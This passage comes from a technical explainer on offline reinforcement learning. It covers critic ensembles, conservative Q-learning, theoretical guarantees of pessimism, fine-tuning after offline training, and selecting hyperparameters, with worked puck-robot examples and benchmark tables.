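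If the critic's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its predicted value without improving, even under a tight KL limit. Suppose errors above 10,000 occur once in ten billion actions, as they would under the x^−2.5 power law. A policy that picks such actions 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.17 from the reference policy, but its predicted value is about 100 higher. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 100 would require a divergence of 5,000. Replacing the limit with a KL penalty does not help, because heavy-tailed errors make Z infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

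If these errors are unrelated to true value, the policy is no worse than the reference policy. But if each overrated action reduces true value by 1,000, choosing such actions 1% of the time lowers the average true value by 10. A KL limit caps the loss when true values are bounded. If they lie between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.17 can lower the average by at most about 0.3 in a single decision, whatever the critic's errors. Over hundreds of decisions, a robot's total loss can be far larger relative to the value of any one decision.

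## Do ensembles of critics show which estimates to distrust?

A policy constraint keeps the puck robot near its recorded pushes even where the critic's estimates for longer pushes are accurate. An ensemble of critics lets the learner be more selective. The learner trains several critics on the same task, compares their estimates for an action, and lowers the action's estimated value if they differ. The actor can still use an unfamiliar action when the estimates are similar.

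The critics usually have the same network design, data and loss, and differ only in their random starting weights. Training moves all their estimates for recorded actions towards similar targets. Far from the data, the estimates still depend heavily on the starting weights, so they differ between critics. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tested ten critics on HalfCheetah's medium dataset and found that their estimates varied more for random actions than for the behaviour policy's actions.

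### Turning disagreement into a penalty

The usual penalty is a multiple of the standard deviation of the critics' estimates:

lower estimate = average − β · standard deviation

The penalty subtracts β standard deviations from the critics' average estimate. With two critics, setting β = 1 gives the lower estimate. Each estimate differs from the average by half the gap between them, so their standard deviation is also half the gap, as Ciosek and colleagues point out, and subtracting it from the average leaves the lower estimate. This uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of critics. The sample version divides by one less, so β would have to be 0.71 to give the lower estimate.

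Suppose two critics estimate three possible first pushes as follows.

| Push | Two estimates | Average | Standard deviation | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 0.79, 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 80 cm | 0.70, 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 120 cm | 0.50, 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the robot picks the 120 cm push and gets no reward. With β = 0.5, the penalty corrects this by moving the 120 cm push to last place, and the robot picks the 80 cm push, the best of the three. With β = 1, the robot picks the familiar 40 cm push, because the penalty now also reverses the correct ranking of 80 cm above 40 cm.

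### Two critics, or two out of ten

Clipped double Q-learning, the method that Fujimoto and colleagues built into TD3, applies the β = 1 penalty when it computes the critics' target:

y = r + γ min( Q̂₁(s′,a′), Q̂₂(s′,a′) )

Slowly updated copies of the critics supply the two estimates, and both critics train towards the same target, y. Because y takes the lower estimate, the second critic can lower the target but never raise it above what the first critic alone would have given. TD3's actor follows the slope of the first critic only, so disagreement between the critics about an action affects the actor only through the targets. Soft actor-critic also trains the actor to maximise the lower estimate.

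The gap between two critics' estimates is a very rough measure of disagreement. If the estimates come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, half the gap averages 0.56, but it is below 0.1 about 11% of the time. An actor that compares many actions will find some where the two critics agree by chance.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced REDQ in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, training ten critics online with 20 updates per environment step. For each update, REDQ draws two critics at random and uses the lower of their estimates in the target for all ten. The actor maximises the average of all ten estimates. Chen and colleagues proved that, if the critics' errors are independent and average zero, the target's average bias depends on how many critics are drawn, not on how many are in the ensemble. Drawing one critic never gives a negative average bias, and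 drawing more lowers the bias. Enlarging the ensemble therefore makes the average estimate less variable without making the targets more pessimistic.

On Ant, REDQ worked best when it drew two critics. The estimates became low enough to harm learning when it drew more, or when the minimum was taken over a whole ensemble of more than three critics. At the same 20 updates per step, soft actor-critic with its usual two critics did poorly on Ant and Humanoid, and using ten critics without taking a minimum did better but still learned more slowly than REDQ.

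Chen and colleagues also measured the critics' errors along the policy's own episodes. REDQ underestimated slightly and by nearly the same amount everywhere, while the errors of the other two algorithms varied widely. This fits the argument that uneven errors do more harm than uniform ones. But they compared actions taken in different states, so the result does not show whether REDQ correctly ranked the actions available in a single state.

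### Hundreds of critics

Offline learning needs more pessimism. SAC-N, introduced by An and colleagues, is soft actor-critic with more critics, and it uses the lowest estimate both in the targets and to train the actor. If the estimates are normally distributed, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2.25 for 50 critics and 3.04 for 500.

SAC-N averaged 84.5 across 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 16.2 for soft actor-critic with two critics and 73.7 for conservative Q-learning. Its actions also ranged further from the recorded ones than conservative Q-learning's did, as one would hope from a penalty that depends on disagreement among critics. An and colleagues tuned the number of critics, using 10 on HalfCheetah, 20 or 100 on Walker2d and 200 or 500 on Hopper. On Hopper's medium dataset, the score was 0.8 with two critics and 100.3 with 500.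 Training with 500 critics took only about twice as long as with two, because a graphics processor can run small networks in parallel, but it used four times the memory. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SAC-N as often needing a large ensemble to perform stably.

Going from 10 critics to 500 only doubles the penalty, so it is odd that Hopper should need so many. An and colleagues traced the problem to critics whose slopes point the same way. Suppose all the critics agree about a recorded action *a*, and the actor moves a short distance k in direction w. Then

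variance of Q̂ⱼ(s, a + kw) ≈ k² · variance of w·∇ₐQ̂ⱼ(s,a)

where j runs over the critics. If every critic has the same slope in direction w, they continue to agree as the actor moves that way, and there is no penalty. For example, suppose one critic adds 1 for each unit of extra length in a push and another subtracts 1, but both wrongly add 0.75 for each unit of turn to the left. Lengthening the push by 0.1 produces a standard deviation of 0.1. Turning it left by 0.1 produces none, and the lower estimate rises by 0.075.

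Their second algorithm, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), adds a term to the critics' loss that makes their slopes at recorded actions less alike. It averaged 85.2, using 10 critics on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 50 critics on Hopper. The table shows scores on Hopper with 50 critics and different weights on the extra term.

| Hopper dataset | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
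| Random | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Medium-replay | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |

EDAC's diversity term rescued the policy on the medium and expert data, made no difference at weight 1 on the more varied medium-replay data, and made the policy worse on the random data. It may do harm there because it makes the critics' slopes cancel, so that their average estimate barely rises in any direction from a recorded action. That would hold the actor near the data even when the data are poor. EDAC's loss also produces some of the disagreement among its critics, so their disagreement is no longer purely a sign of missing data.

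Forcing the critics' values apart, instead of their slopes, did not work. On Walker2d's expert data, the best return from this approach was 511, against 5,236 for EDAC. At the strongest setting, the standard deviation of the critics' values was 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones. EDAC's were 1.2 and 10.5, so its penalty separated random actions from recorded ones much more clearly.

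### Should critics share their targets?

TD3, REDQ, SAC-N and EDAC all train every critic towards the same target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argue that this spoils the measure of uncertainty. Their algorithm, MSG (model standard-deviation gradients), gives each critic a target from its own estimate:

yᵢ = r + γQ̂ᵢ(s′,a′)

A critic that overestimates the value of a state then also overestimates the actions that lead there, so the critics' disagreement reflects uncertainty about the whole trajectory. The actor maximises the critics' average estimate minus β standard deviations, with β usually 4 or 8.

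When critics share targets, the learner subtracts a separate penalty at every step. Suppose each step adds an independent disagreement with standard deviation σ, and the penalty is one standard deviation (β = 1). With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the penalties add up to σ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 100σ. When each critic has its own targets, its errors partly cancel across steps, and the standard deviation of the total is σ/√(1−γ²), or about 7σ.

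Sharing targets can also turn the penalty into a bonus. Training a network to raise one estimate may lower another, so disagreement at one action can affect the estimate at another with a negative weight. Suppose an estimate depends on two independent sources of disagreement, with standard deviations of 1 and 4 and weights of 1 and −0.5. With shared targets, the penalty is the weighted sum of the standard deviations, 1 − 2 = −1, and subtracting it raises the estimate. With independent targets, each critic's errors are combined before the spread is measured, so the penalty is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 and can never be negative. Ghasemipour and colleagues derived this difference for infinitely wide networks. They also simulated linear critics on randomly generated data, where shared targets produced a bonus for at least one action in 221 of 1,000 runs, leaving out runs where the values could diverge.

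MSG was tested on D4RL mazes in which a four-legged robot receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. These are mean scores with the best settings for each task. The IQL scores come from an earlier paper.

| Maze and dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
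| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Changing two lines of code so that the critics shared targets made MSG fail completely on the harder mazes, with either 4 or 64 critics. The evidence is mixed on the walking and running tasks, where four critics with a shared minimum did about as well as MSG, but 64 did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. However, SAC-N, which also shares a minimum, did best on Hopper with 200 or more critics. Sharing may do more harm in the mazes because the reward comes only at the end of a long route, and penalties accumulate along the way.

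Making the critics independent, with 64 separate networks, slowed training to about a ninth of its speed with a single critic. Giving one network 64 separate output layers slowed training only a little, but this version failed in the mazes with most settings.

### When the critics agree on an error

An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its critics share. Each critic's error can be written as c + uᵢ, where c is shared and uᵢ varies between critics. The standard deviation depends only on the uᵢ, so the penalty does not account for c, however many critics there are. Critics with the same architecture and data may well extrapolate in the same way. If ten critics all continue the upward slope in the puck data, they might value a 120 cm push at 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even with β = 4, the lower estimate is 1.4 − 4 × 0.1 = 1.0, which is above the 0.81 of a 40 cm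 push.

Critics' estimates can also agree because all the critics fit the same lucky outcome. If an action appears only once in the data and happened to earn a high reward, every critic can learn that reward exactly, even though one record is weak evidence of the action's average result. Training each critic on a different random sample of the data would reveal some of this uncertainty, because some critics would be trained without the lucky record.

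Ghasemipour and colleagues found that disagreement among critics was not always enough on its own when a dataset contained only expert behaviour, or when small deviations had large consequences, as on Hopper and Walker2d. In those cases they also added a penalty like the one in conservative Q-learning. They reason that critics trained only on expert data have no bad actions to learn from.

The robot that did so badly with best-of-N used an ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained ten critics for each task, each with its own image-processing network, and subtracted half a standard deviation from their average estimate. The critics' training targets used the next movement from the recorded attempt, so an actor could not have corrupted them with unfamiliar actions. The predicted advantage that rose with the number of candidates already included the subtracted penalty, so the penalty did not cancel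 the gain from selecting errors.

The critics may have agreed on their errors. Or they may have disagreed, but the penalty may have been too weak to matter, since MSG subtracted 8 to 16 times as many standard deviations. Kim and colleagues don't report how much the critics disagreed over the chosen movements, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. Raising β on the same frozen critics would help distinguish them.

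### Missing data or random outcomes?

Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcomes. Suppose an action gives a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability. After thousands of attempts, its average value of 1 is known almost exactly, but the next reward is still just as unpredictable. Critics trained on all these attempts will agree on about 1, so an ensemble applies almost no penalty. The methods above therefore target epistemic uncertainty, although they miss the part of it that all the critics share.

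Stochastic Actor-Critic, which Özalp published in January 2026, replaces the ensemble with one critic that predicts a distribution. For each action, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and training adjusts both to make the observed targets likely. The algorithm subtracts β standard deviations from the mean, both when computing targets and when training the actor. The standard deviation mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty. It covers only one step, including randomness in the rewards, next states and the policy's actions, as well as changes in the targets as the policy learns.

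Özalp argues that an online learner should not penalise epistemic uncertainty, because the resulting pessimism makes it explore too little. This objection does not apply to offline learning. The critic's predicted spread for an unfamiliar action is also an extrapolation, so it can be as wrong as the predicted value.

All the tests were online. Stochastic Actor-Critic scored higher on eight of nine tasks than a version with two such critics that used the lower estimate instead of the penalty. On Hopper, it scored 3,364 and the two-critic version scored 944. The single critic had an advantage in this comparison because Özalp tuned its penalty for each task and also its dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The other algorithms did not use dropout.

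Penalising random outcomes also changes what the policy optimises. With β = 0.5, the action that gives a reward of 2 or 0 has a penalised estimate of 0.5, so the agent prefers a guaranteed 0.7. This choice yields less reward on average, and more data will not correct it. In a small navigation task, the agent with a higher β took a detour around a zone with a small chance of a large loss, although the direct route had the higher average return. Some users may want this caution, but it is a different goal from avoiding the critic's errors.

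*Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches. The method subtracts a random multiple of each critic's predicted standard deviation, then uses the lower of two critics' results in the target. It also gives less weight to training examples with a large predicted spread. Gao and colleagues call this spread epistemic, but a spread fitted to random returns would remain even with unlimited data.

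### Adjusting the penalty during training

The best penalty strength varies greatly between tasks. With dropout held fixed, raising Stochastic Actor-Critic's β from 0 to 0.5 increased its score on Hopper from 1,132 to 3,364. The same change lowered its score on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, from 266 to −78. The estimates tended to be too high on tasks where more pessimism helped and too low where it hurt.

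Özalp describes two earlier methods that adjust the penalty automatically. In 2021, Moskovitz and colleagues treated choosing the penalty as a bandit problem, in which a learner tries several options and gradually favours those that give better results. In 2023, Cetin and Celiktutan adjusted the penalty to bring the critic's average bias to zero, raising it when the values were too high and lowering it when they were too low. The average bias can be zero even if the critic overrates bad actions and underrates good ones.

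An online agent can judge a penalty by the returns it then earns, but an offline learner has no such returns. The critics' own predictions are a poor substitute, because a weaker penalty raises the predicted value whether or not the policy improves.

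## What do conservative objectives do, and what does pessimism guarantee?

An ensemble penalty relies on disagreement between critics, so it does nothing about an action that every critic overrates equally. A conservative objective instead adds a term to the critic's training loss that lowers the values of actions the data do not support, and it works even with a single critic. The best-known example is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Cho and colleagues used to train their policies before online practice.

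### Pushing some values down and others up

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the critic to

minimise α · ( E[ Q̂(s,b) ] − E[ Q̂(s,a) ] ) + ½ E[ (Q̂(s,a) − y)² ]

where *s* and *a* are a recorded state and action, *b* is an action that the current policy would take in that state, and y is the usual bootstrapped target. The first average lowers the values of the policy's actions, and the second raises the values of recorded actions. If the policy takes an action exactly as often as it appears in the data, the two effects cancel.

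With a table of values, the result has a simple form. Write π̂(a|s) for the share of recorded actions in state s that are a. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives α(π − π̂) + π̂(Q̂ − y) = 0, so

new Q̂(s,a) = y − α · ( π(a|s)/π̂(a|s) − 1 )

Suppose nine in ten of the puck robot's recorded first pushes are 20 cm, with a target of 0.729, and one in ten is 40 cm, with a target of 0.81. If the actor always pushes 40 cm and α is 0.01, the update lowers the estimate for the longer push by 0.09, to 0.72, and raises the estimate for the shorter push by 0.01, to 0.739, which reverses a correct ranking. If the actor then switches to the shorter push, the penalty moves to that push. The two estimates are equal, at 0.737, when the actor makes the longer push 83% of the time.

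If values are stored in a table, the added term pushes down the value of any action that never appears in the data (π̂ = 0) without limit. With a neural network, the value can't fall as freely, because the same parameters also have to fit the recorded actions. In practice, Kumar and colleagues mostly replaced the first average with log Σ exp Q̂(s,a), a smoothed maximum, so the term mainly pushes down whichever actions currently have the highest estimates.

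### The lower bound and its conditions

Averaged over the recorded actions, the correction in the formula is zero. Averaged over the policy's own actions, it lowers the value by α times

D(s) = Σₐ ( π(a|s) − π̂(a|s) )² / π̂(a|s)

which is never negative and grows as the policy moves away from the data. Kumar and colleagues used this to prove that CQL can give a lower bound on a policy's value. Write V for the policy's true value in a recorded state and V̂ for the average of Q̂ over the policy's actions there. With high probability,

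V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α E[ D(s₀) + γD(s₁) + … ] + E[ e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + … ]

The expectations are over trajectories that follow the policy from state s. The term e(s) accounts for sampling error and is proportional to 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of times s appears in the data. If α is large enough for the D terms to outweigh the e terms, the estimate is not too high. More data reduces the α needed, and with unlimited data any positive α is enough.

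The theorem assumes that a table stores the values, that every action appears in the data for every recorded state, and that the term lowers the values of the policy the critic is evaluating. When the policy copies the data, D is zero, so a few lucky rewards can still make its value too high. The proof also requires the policy to change slowly as it learns, so Kumar and colleagues gave the actor a lower learning rate than the critic. They extended the bound to linear critics and some neural networks, but left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

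The bound applies to the policy's average value, not to each action, because the second average can push the values of common recorded actions too high. Dropping that average gives a lower bound for every action, but a much looser one. Neither version guarantees that the critic ranks actions correctly.

### Predicted and actual returns

Kumar and colleagues tested the bound with neural networks on three Hopper datasets by subtracting the policy's actual discounted return from its average predicted value. A negative difference means the prediction was too low.

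| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the upward term | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |

Only the two versions of CQL predicted values below the actual return, and the upward term made those predictions much less pessimistic. Twenty critics were far too few here, which fits An and colleagues' finding that SAC-N needed 200 or more critics on Hopper.

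BEAR's value predictions were close on two datasets, but a policy constraint does not correct the critic's errors. On Hopper's expert data, BEAR's critic ranked the highest-valued of several random actions above the recorded expert actions. The gap grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse. With CQL, the random actions generally had lower values than the recorded ones, and the policy did not collapse.

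On datasets that mixed random and expert behaviour, CQL scored 92.5 on HalfCheetah, 110.5 on Hopper and 91.1 on Walker2d, while the best scores from earlier methods were 53.0, 11.1 and 2.7. On data from a single policy, it was about level with the best of them. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL did worse on HalfCheetah and Walker2d as the share of random data increased. One possible reason is that the penalty for copying the expert grows as the expert's actions become rarer in the data. By the formula for D, a policy that always copies the expert has D = 1 if half the recorded actions in a state are the expert's and D = 9 if only one in ten is, which makes the penalty nine times as large.

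### Why fixed data call for pessimism

A learner that chooses by its estimates can lose value in three ways, which Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, separate with an exact formula. For a single decision, let a* be the best action and â the one the learner picks. Then

Q(a*) − Q(â) = [ Q(a*) − Q̂(a*) ] + [ Q̂(a*) − Q̂(â) ] + [ Q̂(â) − Q(â) ]

The first bracket is the error for the best action, which Jin and colleagues call "intrinsic uncertainty". Which action is best does not depend on the data, so this error averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The second is the optimisation error, which is never positive if the learner picks the highest estimate. The third is the error for the chosen action, which is the disappointment that Smith and Winkler described. Jin and colleagues call it "spurious correlation", because the same data determine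 both the estimates and the choice. With several decisions, the formula sums the errors at each step, along the best policy's path for the first bracket and the learned policy's path for the third.

More data on the best action may not help. Suppose one action is worth 1 and appears 10,000 times in the data, while ten others are worth 0 and appear once each, and every recorded reward has a normal error with standard deviation 1. The learner's estimate of the good action's value is almost exact, but 82% of the time at least one bad action has a recorded reward above 1, and the learner picks a bad action.

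A penalty Γ can remove the third bracket's contribution. Jin and colleagues require that, with high probability, Γ is at least as large as the error for every state and action at once. Write L = Q̂ − Γ for the penalised estimate and let the learner pick the action with the highest L. For a single decision,

Q(a*) − Q(â) ≤ Q(a*) − L(â) ≤ Q(a*) − L(a*) ≤ 2Γ(a*)

The first inequality holds because L never exceeds the true value, the second because â has the highest L, and the third because Q̂(a*) is too low by at most Γ(a*). The result doesn't depend on the bad actions' penalties. In the example, a penalty of 3/√N for an action with N records is valid about 97% of the time. It lowers the good action's estimate by 0.03 and each bad action's by 3, so the learner now picks a bad action about once in 2,800 attempts.

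For longer problems, the loss is at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. Jin and colleagues calculate a valid penalty for problems in which the rewards and transitions are linear in known features. This penalty has the same form as the exploration bonus in some online algorithms, but it is subtracted instead of added. If the data cover the best policy's path well, the bound on the loss halves when the number of recorded trajectories quadruples. They also prove that no algorithm can have a much better worst-case guarantee in these problems.

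### One overestimate is enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing whole policies. Let J be a policy's true return and Ĵ its predicted value. If the learner picks the policy with the highest Ĵ, its loss is at most

min over p of [ (J(best) − J(p)) + (J(p) − Ĵ(p)) ] + max over p of [ Ĵ(p) − J(p) ]

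The minimum is small if there is one good policy that the learner does not underestimate by much. The maximum is small only if the learner does not greatly overestimate any policy. The learner can therefore underestimate most policies without harm, but a single large overestimate can lead it to choose a bad one. Buckman and colleagues expect this to matter in most real tasks, because bad policies far outnumber good ones and the data contain little information about most of them.

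Suppose the learner subtracts a fraction w of a valid penalty u(p) from each policy's predicted value. The bound becomes

min over p of [ J(best) − J(p) + (1+w)·u(p) ] + (1−w) · max over p of u(p)

If the best policy's penalty is 0.1 and the largest is 10, the bound is 10.1 with no pessimism, 5.15 at w = 0.5 and 0.2 at w = 1. Since no policy's penalty exceeds the largest, increasing w up to 1 never makes this bound worse. But Buckman and colleagues say that the best w generally lies between the extremes. The w that minimises a worst-case bound can be higher than the w that gives the best results on an ordinary problem.

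They also treat policy constraints as a crude form of the same penalty that doesn't account for how much data there is. An imitation penalty is as large for an action with a million records as for one with ten, if both make up the same share of the data. As a result, even unlimited data does not guarantee that the learner finds the best policy. Unless the user lowers α as the dataset grows, CQL's correction has the same weakness, because it depends on the ratio π/π̂ and not on the number of records.

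### What the data must cover

Older guarantees for offline learning required data on every policy the learner might consider. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, need data only on a policy good enough to be worth matching. For each policy, their method keeps every critic whose Bellman error on the data is small and scores the policy by the lowest value that any of these critics gives it at the start. It then picks the policy with the highest score:

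maximise over π the minimum over f of f(s₀,π), where f fits the data for policy π

Suppose the puck data contain 20 and 40 cm pushes at every distance the robot needs, but nothing longer. All the critics that fit the data then give two 40 cm pushes a value of about 0.9, so that policy has a high score. Some of these critics give a 120 cm push a high value and others a low one, and the score is the low value, so the learner rejects the push despite having no data on it. The 80 cm push also gets a low score, although it would earn 1. The learner can therefore match the best policy that the data cover, but it isn't guaranteed to match the best policy overall.

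Xie and colleagues measure how well the data cover a policy by comparing a critic's average squared Bellman error along the policy's path with its average on the data. C is the largest ratio of the first to the second across the available critics. The learned policy's return falls short of the return of any policy with a finite C by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of recorded steps, plus a term that depends on how well the available critics can represent the values. C can be small even if the policy visits quite different states from those in the data, as long as critics that are accurate on the data are also accurate on the states the policy visits.

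This approach takes the lowest value only at the initial state, among critics that must be consistent from one step to the next. Penalising every state and action separately can add up to much more pessimism, and Xie and colleagues warn that too much can be "equally damaging". Their guarantee requires the set of critics to contain a good approximation to every policy's Q-function and to the Bellman target computed from any critic in the set. Searching over all policies and critics is impractical, so they also give a faster version with a slightly weaker guarantee. *OPRIDE* (2026) builds on the same idea for offline learning from preferences.

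### A game between actor and critic

In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) apply pessimism to the difference between the new policy and the behaviour policy. For a policy π and a critic f, define

G(π,f) = E[ f(s,b) − f(s,a) ], with a from the data and b from π

and let B(π,f) be the average squared Bellman error on the data. The critic minimises G + βB, so it looks for a value function that roughly fits the data and makes the new policy look as poor as possible beside the recorded behaviour. The actor maximises G, taking the critic's response into account. A smaller β puts less weight on fitting the data and so means more pessimism.

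Under ideal conditions, the resulting policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy for every β. The policy's true Q-function, Qᵖ, has no Bellman error, and the critic could have chosen it. Its actual choice f therefore satisfies

(1−γ) · ( J(π) − J(behaviour) ) = G(π,Qᵖ) ≥ G(π,f) + βB(π,f) ≥ G(π,f)

The equality is the performance difference lemma with the two policies swapped, so G is at most 1−γ times the true improvement. The actor can always get G = 0 by copying the behaviour policy, so the policy that maximises G has G ≥ 0, and its true improvement can't be negative.

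The proof assumes unlimited data, an exact solution to the game, a set of critics that includes every policy's true Q-function, and an actor that can represent the behaviour policy. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests with neural networks, the learned policy beat the behaviour policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10. A version that was pessimistic about the policy's total return beat it only for a narrow range of β.

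G is the term that CQL adds to its loss, and the two critics have the same weighting when α = 1/(2β). CQL holds the target fixed during each critic update, while the game's update also includes the effect of the critic's changes on the target. CQL's critic, like the game's, is trained to make the new policy look worse than the data, which may be another reason for CQL's success.

### How large should the penalty be?

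In the earlier example, the true value of an action is a − a² and the critic has learned a − 0.25a². Subtracting a penalty of ka² from the critic's estimate moves its maximum to a = 2/(1+4k).

| k | Chosen action | Penalised estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The critic's error is 0.75a², so the penalty ka² is valid when k is at least 0.75. At k = 0.5 the penalty is too small and the estimate is still too high, but the actor keeps most of the available gain. At k = 2, Jin and colleagues' bound on the loss is 1, while the actual loss is 0.08. However large k becomes, the actor at worst stays at a = 0 and misses a gain of 0.25, compared with a loss of 2.25 when there is no penalty.

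The penalty hurts instead if the critic is nearly right far from the data. Suppose the true value is a − 0.3a², which peaks at 0.83 when a = 1.67. With k = 0, the actor still goes to a = 2, but the true value there is 0.80, only 0.03 below the peak. With k = 2, it stops at a = 0.22, where the true value is 0.21, or 0.63 below the peak. In both cases, the critic's error on recorded actions between 0 and 0.1 is less than 0.01, so we could not tell from slightly noisy data which penalty is better.

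Nobody knows in advance how a neural network's error varies across inputs, and a penalty certain to exceed it everywhere would usually be too large to be useful. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) assumes a valid penalty in its proof and proposes to get one from an ensemble of critics, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The proof does not apply if all the critics share an error.

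Newer methods use similar approximations. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) take the lower of two critics' estimates and move each action from the policy a short distance in the direction that raises this lower estimate most. They use the new action in the training updates instead of training the critic towards lower values. The distance shrinks to zero during training. They report that adding this step to TD3+BC and to a method with a diffusion policy improves results on D4RL.

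### When too much caution costs more

Low value estimates can cause problems when a policy trained offline starts training online. Suppose the puck robot has learned to push 40 cm twice, which earns 0.9, but CQL has lowered the estimate of that return to 0.3. While exploring, the robot makes a first push of 10 cm and finishes with 20 cm pushes, for a return of 0.656. This is a worse way to reach the mark, but its return is more than twice the critic's estimate for the original policy, so the actor may switch to it.

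Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, observed what looks like this process when they fine-tuned CQL on a task of picking up an object and placing it in a container. When fine-tuning began, the success rate dropped and the critic's average estimate rose sharply. The success rate recovered as the estimates reached the scale of the true returns.

Their correction stops lowering an estimate once it falls below the behaviour policy's value in that state, V_b(s). It changes the first average in CQL's added term to

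E[ max( Q̂(s,b), V_b(s) ) ]

When Q̂ is below V_b, the maximum of the two is V_b, which does not depend on the critic's parameters, so the downward push on Q̂ disappears. V_b comes from recorded returns, so it needs no bootstrapping. If the behaviour policy pushes 20 cm at a time, V_b at the start is 0.729. Keeping the learned policy's value above 0.729 prevents the 0.656 return from looking like an improvement.

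The table gives average scores on 11 tasks that involve mazes, a kitchen, or manipulation with a robot hand or arm. The last column gives the average shortfall during practice, from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible).

| Method | Before practice | After practice | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, then no conservative term | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |

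The correction mattered most with narrow data. On a maze with varied data, CQL's values were already above V_b, and CQL performed about as well as Cal-QL. When Nakamoto and colleagues used data from a single route, CQL's performance dropped as its values rose, and it never recovered, while Cal-QL's performance did not drop.

Dropping the conservative term gave the worst result in the table. But Cho and colleagues found that dropping it gave equal or better final success on four tasks when practice used only new data. The difference may be partly because Nakamoto and colleagues mixed old and new data. An unconstrained critic that keeps training on old data can still overrate actions the robot has not tried.

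The best amount of caution can also depend on the task the policy will face later. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a learned model of the environment to train several policies offline, each with different weights on predicted return and avoiding uncertainty. The most cautious policy did best when training continued online on the same task, but the most optimistic one did best when the rewards and dynamics changed. The same reversal appeared in four other settings with different tasks and data. The proposed method therefore keeps a range of policies and learns online which one to use in each state, based on rewards that are unavailable during offline training.

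## Can one tell when to stop optimising without measuring the true return?

Every remedy described so far has a strength setting, such as the weight on an imitation penalty, the number of critics or CQL's α. The best setting differs between tasks, and researchers usually find it by running the finished policies in a simulator. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) points out that most offline papers report results for the best settings and don't address how a user would find them. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes tuning on trial runs that papers don't report. Published scores therefore tend to show how well a method works when someone can measure the true return.

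### Choosing by predicted value

Choosing the setting whose policy has the highest predicted value, without measuring the true return, favours policies that exploit the critic's errors. In the earlier example of an actor with an imitation penalty, raising the weight λ on the critic from 0.1 to 20 raises the predicted value from 0.10 to 0.97, but λ = 20 gives the worst policy of the four settings.

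When each setting trains its own critic, even an error that is the same for every action affects how that critic's policy compares with another critic's policy.

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) measured how misleading predicted values can be. They trained 256 policies with different settings for each of a range of simulated tasks: 64 with plain imitation, 128 with a method that imitates actions with high estimates more strongly, and 64 with D4PG, a descendant of DDPG that follows the critic without any penalty. All three methods trained their critics with the same loss. The researchers then ran each policy for 100 episodes to find its true return.

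The critics overestimated the return on every task, most for D4PG and least for plain imitation. On tasks with a simulated humanoid that sees through a camera, D4PG had the highest predicted values but performed worst.

### Training a second critic

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) freezes the finished policy and trains a new critic for it, using the target r + γQ̂(s′,π(s′)). Freezing the policy breaks the feedback loop in which it adapts to the critic's errors.

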